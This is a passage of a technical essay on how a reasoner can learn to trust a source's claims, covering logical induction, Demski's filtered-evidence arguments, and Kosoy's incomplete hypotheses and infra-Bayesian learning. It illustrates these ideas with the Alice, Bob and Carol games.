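Suppose this trader buys only when the price is below 0.90, and after each purchase waits for the proof source to confirm the claim before buying again. It never has more than 90 cents at risk. If all his claims are theorems, it gains at least 10 cents on each purchase, so its profit would grow without limit if the market kept pricing his claims below 0.90. The market must therefore, from some day on, price each claim at 0.90 or more on the day he makes it. The same argument with 0.99 or 0.999 shows that these prices tend to 1.

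The paper calls the general result provability induction. Take any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, such that an efficient program can write down the nth. Then

the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows

The length of the proofs doesn't matter, even if the proof source takes a day to confirm the first claim and a billion years to confirm the hundredth. The paper compares the proof-free source to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for finding correct formulas without proving them, and the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of them to start believing the rest.

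This result applies to the source who slowly recites the theorems of PA, since a program can produce his nth claim quickly. The completely trusting listener had to believe all his future claims at once, which made her credences uncomputable. The logical inductor only has to catch up with his claims one at a time, so on day n it may still assign low probability to what he will say on day 10n.

The trust trader gains little if the market already prices the source's claims near 1, and it loses what it paid if a claim is false. If the proof source never settles a claim, there is always an assignment on which the share is worthless, so the trader can't count the purchase as a gain. A record of correct theorems is therefore no direct reason for the market to put a high price on his claims about questions that PA leaves open.

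An imperfect source can still be useful. *Logical Induction* proves that if the truth of a sequence of sentences looks random to every efficient trader, their prices tend to the proportion that are true. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 0.10 if the digits really are hard to predict. Similarly, if a source were right nine times in ten, and no efficient trader could tell in advance which claims were wrong, the prices of its claims should approach 0.90.

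One false claim would reduce a credence in perfect honesty to 0, whereas the trust trader would lose only its stake, which it can earn back. The trader also doesn't bet on what the source will say next, or whether he will ever speak again, because it acts only when he makes a claim.

### Honesty as an axiom

The reasoner can also trust him completely from the start. For each sentence X, the proof source adds the axiom "if he says X, then X" to its list. There are infinitely many such axioms, but a program can print them, so the proof source can add a few every day. It also lists what he says as he says it.

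His claims now have the same effect on prices as proofs. Once "he says X" and the axiom for X are both on the list, X is true on every assignment that agrees with the list. A share of X is then certain to be worth $1, so its price must go to 1, even if PA alone can neither prove nor refute X.

The axioms also affect prices before he speaks. If "he says X" trades at 0.30 and X at 0.20, a trader can sell a share of "he says X", buy a share of X, and keep the 0.10 difference. If he does say X, then X is true, and the share the trader bought covers the one it sold. In the long run, the market therefore can't price X below "he says X". For any claim he has a positive limiting probability of making, the limiting probability of X given that he says X is 1, which is the complete-trust rule. Prices on any particular day may still violate this rule.

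Complete trust makes the criterion useless if he says something that PA refutes. Once his claim, its axiom and the refutation are all on the list, no assignment agrees with the list. The traders' holdings then can't be valued, so no trader can ever count as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion. By contrast, an ordinary trader who trusted him would have lost less than a dollar.

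A safer version uses the extra symbol H from the discussion of Tarski's theorem, with axioms of the form "if H and the source says X, then X". If the source says something refutable, "not H" becomes a theorem and the price of H goes to 0. If the rest of the list is consistent, the guarantees still hold for the other prices.

If he never says anything that conflicts with the theorems or with his other claims, H stays undecided. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of an undecided sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the reasoner neither rules out his honesty nor becomes certain of it. The paper also proves that the prices conditional on H satisfy the criterion for a proof source that has H as an axiom. The reasoner can therefore estimate what would follow if he were honest, and its estimates improve over time.

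It is harder to say how a good record affects the probability of H. A trader who bought shares of H and held them could never collect, however long the source went without a mistake, because "not H" would always remain possible. The trust trader can profit from each of the source's claims in turn, but the bet on all of them is never settled.

### What the theorems guarantee

Most of these results describe what happens in the long run. Every price converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. For an efficiently generated sequence of theorems, the day-n price of the nth theorem tends to 1, so for any margin of error, only finitely many of these prices differ from 1 by more than that margin.

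These theorems don't establish when the last bad price will occur. The paper also proves that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't break the criterion. A market could therefore price every claim of a perfectly honest source at 0.01 for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. A listener who consults it today has no guarantee that today's credence is any good.

The reasoner also need not become certain of a general law by seeing its instances. It fails the Gaifman condition, as any computable reasoner must if its credences are coherent in the limit. For example, for large n, the reasoner comes to believe "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n characters" by day n. But its credence in "PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length" stays below 1 forever, because PA can't prove that statement.

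Garrabrant and his colleagues say that the algorithm wastes its resources, that its guarantees come with "poor convergence bounds", and that it is "ultimately impractical". It also can't prioritize the questions that matter for a decision, so someone who needs to know by tomorrow whether to believe a source about a particular sentence can't make it work on that sentence first.

Polynomial time is a convenient standard of efficiency, but according to the paper, the definition would also work with a stricter one. If traders had to prepare their orders in time proportional to n², for example, the reasoner would have fewer traders to guard against and would run faster. It would also miss any pattern that takes longer than that to spot, including any in a source's claims if those claims take longer to generate.

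### Whether the reasoner conditions on the claim

Bayesians deal with filtered evidence by conditioning on the observation of X rather than on X itself. Demski argues that a logical inductor doesn't need to do this. The proof source adds X to its list, with no information about who established X or why they chose to report it, and the inductor's prices adjust to X itself. According to Demski, the inductor would still learn the right answer to the Monty Hall problem, because otherwise a trader could exploit the inductor.

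This could work over a long series of games in which the contestant always picks door 1. We keep only the rounds in which the list comes to include "there is a goat behind door 3". Under the usual rules, the car is behind door 2 in two-thirds of these rounds. If the price of "the car is behind door 2" then goes to 1/2, a trader that buys a share each time gains an average of 1/6 of a dollar per round, or about $100 over 600 rounds. The price has to move towards 2/3 to stop these gains.

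Demski raises the objection to his own view that the traders are implicitly conditioning on the observation. The trader in this example does seem to do so, since it buys when the report about door 3 arrives and would not buy if the list had included a report about door 2 instead. Its profit comes from the connection between reports and cars, which a Bayesian would put in the sophisticated space. Demski thinks that calling this conditioning stretches the term, because the reasoner's method doesn't separate a fact from its discovery or require the reasoner to take account of all the evidence.

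Both descriptions fit the same prices, but a Bayesian who knows the host's rule gets the right answer in the first round, while the logical inductor has to see many rounds before its prices are right. The inductor needs no theory of the host, but if the game is played only once, it has no earlier rounds to learn from.

Leaving out how a fact came to light also makes the reasoner's estimates less accurate. Suppose that in half of all games the host follows the usual rules, and in the other half he accidentally falls against door 2 or door 3 and opens it. If the list records only that there is a goat behind door 3, the best probability to assign to door 2 is 0.60, because the car is there in 60% of such rounds. A listener who could see whether the host tripped would assign 1/2 if he did and 2/3 if he followed the rules. The reasoner can match her only if the list also records how the door came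 open.

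## Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The trust trader buys a share of X when the source claims X, and takes no position on anything else. Vanessa Kosoy has developed a theory of learning in which every hypothesis can be this narrow. In the discussion under Demski's post on filtered evidence, she used it to rethink the completely trusting listener. She blamed the honesty condition because it contains an implicit unbounded quantifier. Under that condition, X is true if the source will *ever* say X, so to apply it today, the listener may have to search through everything the source will say from now on.

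### Bob's questions and Carol's answers

In Kosoy's example, a listener named Alice deals repeatedly with two people, Bob and Carol. Bob asks her yes-or-no questions, and she gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. Carol gives Alice questions along with their answers. Alice knows little about either of them at first.

If Carol is perfectly honest, Alice can use the rule that if Carol will ever give Y as the answer to X, then Y is the right answer when Bob asks X. Suppose Alice has worked out which program Carol follows. If Carol has already covered X when Bob asks it, Alice only has to remember the answer. Otherwise she has to run the program forward until X comes up, and if it never does, she will search forever. When Carol recites the theorems of PA, Demski's proof implies that no program can always give the answers this rule requires. Kosoy concludes that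 the rule may be too hard to compute for Alice to have it in her prior, in which case she can't learn it.

A time limit makes the rule manageable. If Bob asks X at time t, and Carol answers X with Y by time t + 1000, then the right answer is Y. Alice has already heard what Carol said up to time t, so she only needs to run the program for 1,000 more steps. If Carol will answer X at time 9,000, the rule lets Alice answer correctly when Bob asks at 8,500, but doesn't help her when he asks at 5,000.

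The limit moves forward as time passes. The earlier listener, who trusted only claims that met a fixed deadline, had to keep doubting a late claim even after hearing it. Alice never has to do that, because her rule is about the answer Bob will accept at time t. But if she also believed that the right answers never change and that Bob will keep returning to every question, the answer he accepts at time 8,500 would have to match the one he accepts at time 5,000, and she would again have to search Carol's whole future.

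Kosoy says that even with the time limit, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can't express the rule. Such a hypothesis gives a probability to everything Alice might observe, including which question Bob asks next. Bob may be too complicated for her to simulate, and Carol's honesty has no bearing on what he asks.

Alice could guess how Bob picks questions, but a bad guess can make her lose a good belief about Carol. Suppose there are eight questions, Carol has answered them all correctly, and Bob only asks the first two. Alice compares two complete hypotheses. Under the first, Carol is honest and Bob picks any of the eight questions with equal probability. Under the second, the right answers are coin tosses and Bob picks either of the first two questions with equal probability. In each round, the first hypothesis gives what happens a probability of 1/8 × 1 = 1/8, and the second gives it 1/2 ×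 1/2 = 1/4. After ten rounds, the odds have moved by a factor of 1,024 against honesty, even though Carol was right every time.

Alice can fix this by adding a third hypothesis that combines Carol's honesty with the better account of Bob. But if there are 20 regularities that might or might not hold, she needs a hypothesis for each of the 2^20 combinations, about a million. Alternatively, she can do what statisticians do in regression and take the questions as given, assigning probabilities only to the answers. This works here because it leaves Bob's questions out of the hypothesis. Kosoy's theory goes further by letting each hypothesis leave out a different part of the world.

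### A hypothesis as a set of distributions

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a set containing one distribution.

Suppose Carol has told Alice that the answer to question X is yes and has not mentioned question Z. Bob will now ask one of the two questions. Carol's honesty corresponds to the set of all distributions that give probability 0 to "Bob asks X and the answer is no". The table shows two members of this set and their average, which is also a member.

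| Bob's question and the right answer | First member | Second member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, yes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| X, no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Z, no | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The probability that Bob asks X can be anything from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis does not favour any value over another. Economists and philosophers call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

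One of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor that shows 0, 1 or 2. With probability 0.3 it gives a random reading, and otherwise it shows the true state, about which the hypothesis assumes nothing. Each reading therefore has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. In another example, the observations are 0s and 1s that come in pairs. The second in each pair always equals the first, and the first can follow any rule or none. If the first is a fact and the second is someone's report of it, this hypothesis describes a perfectly honest reporter.

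### How a forecaster learns part of the truth

Bayesian learning theory usually assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes her later framework, infra-Bayesianism, as a response to the case where none of them describes the real world. Her 2017 paper makes an intermediate assumption, that the world satisfies at least one of the incomplete hypotheses on a list but can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

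In the paper, a forecaster watches an endless series of observations and, after each one, gives a probability distribution over the whole future. Its list of hypotheses can be infinite, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Several hypotheses may be true together. An adversary may choose the observations in response to the forecasts, provided the choices satisfy a hypothesis on the list.

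The method adapts the market behind logical induction. Gamblers replace the traders, and the forecast serves as the prices. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, so no gambler with a limited budget can make an unlimited profit.

Each hypothesis has its own gamblers, who bet when the forecast falls outside its set. Because the set is closed and convex, there is always a bet with a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set than under a forecast outside it. Suppose the forecast gives the sensor only a 0.04 probability of showing 0. A gambler can pay 4 cents for a share worth $1 if the reading is 0. Every distribution in the sensor's set gives this a probability of at least 0.10, so the gambler expects to gain at least 6 cents. If the forecaster kept making errors of this size, the gambler's profit would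 grow without limit, so the forecast has to approach the set.

Kosoy's main theorem states that, for every true hypothesis M on the list, with probability 1,

distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as n grows

where Fₙ is the forecast after n observations and Mₙ is the hypothesis conditioned on them. The measure of distance can give less weight to events further in the future. For the honest reporter, Kosoy shows that the forecast's probability that a report k places ahead will be true tends to 1 for any fixed k.

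This guarantee is weaker than the one a Bayesian gets from a true hypothesis with a positive prior. The listener who put 1% probability on perfect honesty became increasingly confident that all the source's future claims were true. Kosoy's forecaster learns to rely on the next ten reports, or the next ten thousand, but the theorem doesn't imply that it ever becomes confident that the reporter will never make a mistake.

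MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result, emphasises that the method allows predictions about environments as complex as the agent or more so. These predictions cover the features that the hypotheses describe, such as whether reports match the facts. Kosoy leaves computing time out of the paper, and a fixed-point theorem doesn't give a quick way to find the prices. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the learning takes.

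### Choosing by the worst case

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, replaced the earlier work on incomplete hypotheses with a broader framework. An infra-Bayesian agent values each action by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest value.

For Alice, Carol's honesty guarantees a point for answering yes to X but guarantees nothing about Z. Either answer to Z could lose her a point, while tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 whatever the right answer is. She therefore answers yes to X and tosses a coin for Z.

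Alice can also be unsure whether Carol is honest. Infra-Bayesianism can combine hypotheses in two ways, called classical and Knightian mixtures in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). To make use of partial trust in Carol, Alice needs the classical mixture, because a Knightian mixture has no weights. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.9 to Carol's honesty and 0.1 to a hypothesis that allows any answer. In the classical mixture, answering yes to X is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. In the Knightian mixture, its value is the worst case over both hypotheses, a loss of one point, so she would do better to toss a coin.

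Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the reward it would have expected from them, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If every set has a single member, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners. Regret is the reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. The agent was designed to do well in the worst case, so this result is mainly a check that the method works. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are far simpler than an endless list of claims.

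### How fast and at what cost

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, supply the learning rates that the 2017 theorem lacked. Their estimator is also a market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who gains wealth when the hypothesis is true and the forecast strays from its set. In each round, they measure the forecast's error as its squared Hellinger distance from the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows. This is 0 when the forecast is in the set and can't exceed 1. For a finite list of N hypotheses and any true hypothesis on it, the total error over all rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

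ln(2N / δ)

Suppose Bob draws on 20 questions, and each hypothesis is a complete answer key that leaves open which question he asks. There are 2^20 keys, and the bound for δ = 0.01 is about 19, so at most 190 rounds can have an error of 0.1 or more, however long the game goes on. The bottleneck in this example is computation rather than data. With 100 questions the bound rises only to about 75, but a learner who ran the market directly would need 2^100 bettors, about as many as the combinations that the listener with 100 switches could not handle.

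A reasoner also has to turn good forecasts into good decisions. Appel and Kosoy measure regret as the shortfall from the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. In two settings, they prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches 0. In one setting, their bound grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space, whereas the bound from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew with its square. In the other, which has multi-step episodes, an earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for this second setting is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T.

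Leaving part of the world open can also slow learning. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis gives a set of permitted answers to each question, and the learner also predicts a set. She makes an overconfidence mistake if the answer falls outside her set, and an underconfidence mistake if her set includes an answer that the true hypothesis forbids.

One of Kosoy's examples applies directly to a source. Suppose a source has settled on yes for exactly one of 1,000 questions and may answer yes or no to the other 999. The learner doesn't know which question is settled. If she predicts only "yes" and the answer is no, she has made a mistake and ruled out that question as the settled one. If she allows both answers, she makes a mistake every time the settled question comes up, and she can't tell from the answer that she made one. In the worst case, even the best method makes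 999 mistakes. A learner with 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, each giving one answer per question, can always keep her mistakes below ten.

Kosoy proves that in general, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows as √N, or grows in proportion to N. These results assume that one of the hypotheses is true and don't depend on how long the learner takes to compute her predictions.

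Two papers by Kosoy (2026) address the computing time that prediction requires. *Stringological sequence prediction I* gives fast predictors for highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction II* describes a sequence by listing some symbols outright and giving copying rules for the rest, such as "every second symbol repeats the one before". If a sequence of length n has a description with m items, a polynomial-time algorithm predicts it with at most m log n mistakes, up to a constant factor. For m = 10 and n = 1,000,000, m log n is about 200.

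The rule for the honest reporter is a copying rule of this kind. But a description has to account for every symbol, including the facts being reported. If those facts have no pattern, the description must list them all. Then m is at least half of n, and the bound exceeds the length of the sequence. The algorithm's guarantee therefore covers sources whose whole output is regular, but not an honest source in an irregular world. The third paper, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), introduces more measures of this type and presents them as possible tractable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence and is uncomputable.

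### When Bob and Carol both reveal answers

Kosoy also proposed a more symmetrical version of the game, in which Bob and Carol each ask a question, let Alice answer, and then reveal the right answer. Alice gains a point whenever she is right.

Perfect honesty becomes the hypothesis that once either of them has revealed an answer, that answer will be right whenever anyone asks the question again. The hypothesis has no time limit, but it is easy to use because Alice only has to keep a list of the answers she has heard and look up each new question on it.

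A second hypothesis is a model of Carol. When she asks a question, the model gives her answer in time for Alice to use it. This hypothesis is also tractable if Carol's program is quick. The conjunction of the two hypotheses is not tractable. Suppose Bob asks X, which nobody has asked before, and Carol's program will ask X a billion steps from now and reveal the answer yes. If both hypotheses are true, Bob must now reveal yes as well, but Alice would have to run the program for a billion steps to find this out. If Carol is never going to ask X, Alice might never find out.

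| Question | Honesty alone | Model of Carol alone | Both, learned separately | Their conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob repeats an old question | Settled | Open | Settled | Settled |
| Carol asks a new question | Open | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Bob asks a new question that Carol will ask much later | Open | Open | Open | Settled |
| Bob asks a new question that Carol will never ask | Open | Open | Open | Open |

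The third row shows why honesty looked intractable in the first game. In both games, honesty rules out any record where Bob and Carol answer the same question differently. In the first game, Alice used this to infer Bob's answer from Carol's future answer, an inference that already combines honesty with a model of Carol. In the second game, whoever answers later has to agree with whoever answered earlier, so Alice only has to look at past answers.

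Alice can learn both hypotheses without learning their conjunction. A Bayesian can't do this, because credences of 0.9 in each imply a credence of at least 0.8 in both together. The conditions in Demski's proof put the same constraint on his listener.

Kosoy's 2017 theorem partly closes the gap between the two hypotheses and their conjunction. The forecaster in that paper does give a single probability distribution. Suppose both hypotheses are true and on its list. For any number of steps k, and for those of Bob's questions that Carol will also ask within the next k steps, the forecaster eventually gives probabilities near 1 both to Bob's answer agreeing with Carol's and to Carol's answer being the one her program produces. It must then be nearly certain of Bob's answer. In effect, it learns time-limited honesty for every k, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes for each k, and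 it assumes a forecaster with unlimited computing time.

### Betting on what Carol would say

Demski liked the example of Alice and Carol because "Carol's answers are correct" seems a very simple thought, but a bounded Bayesian can't represent it. He was not satisfied with the time limit, however. Discussions of filtered evidence normally assume that any claim the listener observes is true, and he considered weakening this assumption a radical departure. Alice appears to an outsider to be approximating a belief in perfect honesty as well as she can, but Demski objected that from the inside she "simply can't conceive of perfect honesty". He found this philosophically unsatisfying and potentially concerning for AI alignment, though he did not explain the second worry. He would prefer an agent that could explicitly suspect that a source is perfectly honest and use tractable approximations to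 reason about it, but he admitted that this might not be achievable.

Kosoy defends a "behaviorist" interpretation, in which believing something means behaving optimally given that it is true. On this view, Alice may be able to believe either that Carol is honest or that Carol follows a certain program, but not both at once.

Demski suggested a way to bring Carol's honesty into the game. Whenever Alice gets one of Bob's questions wrong, she has to bet on what Carol would say if Carol ever covered that question. For example, suppose Alice answers no to X, and Bob reveals that the right answer is yes. Someone then offers Alice a bet that Carol will say yes if she ever covers X. If Carol never covers X, Alice gets her stake back.

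Someone who believes that Carol is perfectly honest should accept this bet at any odds without simulating Carol, because the right answer is already known. But the time-limited rule covers only what Carol says within 1,000 steps of Bob's question. Carol might come to X after 5,000 steps, and the rule leaves open what she would say then. If Alice judges by the worst case and has only this rule to go on, she should risk nothing. By Kosoy's own behavioural standard, this Alice doesn't believe that Carol is perfectly honest, so Demski's objection to the time-limited version is correct.

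In the symmetrical game, Alice does accept the bet, because her hypothesis requires Carol to agree with Bob about X, however late Carol gets to it. The game includes a bet of this kind, since Alice has to answer Carol's question before Carol reveals the answer. Before Bob reveals anything, Alice would also accept a bet that his answer and Carol's will match if Carol ever covers X. She can be sure of this without any idea what the answer is. Kosoy presented the symmetrical game in reply to Demski's objection, and Demski was impressed by how much incomplete hypotheses could do.

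Alice might still refuse a third bet. Suppose Bob has asked X but not yet revealed the answer, and Carol's program will output yes after a billion steps. A Bayesian who was certain of both hypotheses would stake anything on yes. Alice has learned both, but she can't run the program that far, so she tosses a coin. She fails to believe the conjunction of the two hypotheses, and her refusal is not evidence that she doubts Carol. Demski's preferred agent, which reasons about honesty by approximation, could refuse this bet too.

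Rohin Shah was not persuaded that the behavioural view separates the two beliefs. He thought that believing the model of Carol already meant knowing everything she would ever say, and he suspected that a more formal treatment would clear up his confusion. The answer seems to depend on which questions Alice faces, so on the behavioural view, whether she can believe something depends partly on the decisions she has to make. If Carol only asks her own questions, one at a time, behaving optimally given the model means running it one step at a time. If Bob starts to ask "Will Carol ever cover X?", behaving optimally means solving a problem that may have no computable solution.

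Claims that nobody checks are a different problem. Suppose Carol says that the answer to X is yes, and neither she nor Bob ever returns to X. The record satisfies Alice's hypothesis whether Carol's answer was true or false, because the hypothesis only compares answers with each other. The hypothesis that Carol always tells the truth would require the true answer to be yes. No reward in the game depends on this difference, so on Kosoy's view there is nothing further for Alice to believe. A listener who wants to know the true answer to X, and not only what Bob will accept, has a reason to side with Demski.

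Alice also has no obvious number to report if someone asks how likely Carol is to be perfectly honest. A bettor's share of the total wealth in Appel and Kosoy's market doesn't measure how likely its hypothesis is, because the shares add up to 1 even though several hypotheses can be true at once. If "Carol is honest" and "Carol follows this program" are both true, their bettors can't both hold more than half of the wealth, so a small share doesn't mean that a hypothesis is doubtful. The weights in a classical mixture also add up to 1. If Alice wanted a credence of 0.9 in each of these two hypotheses, she would have to give their conjunction, which she can't compute, a weight of at least 0.8.
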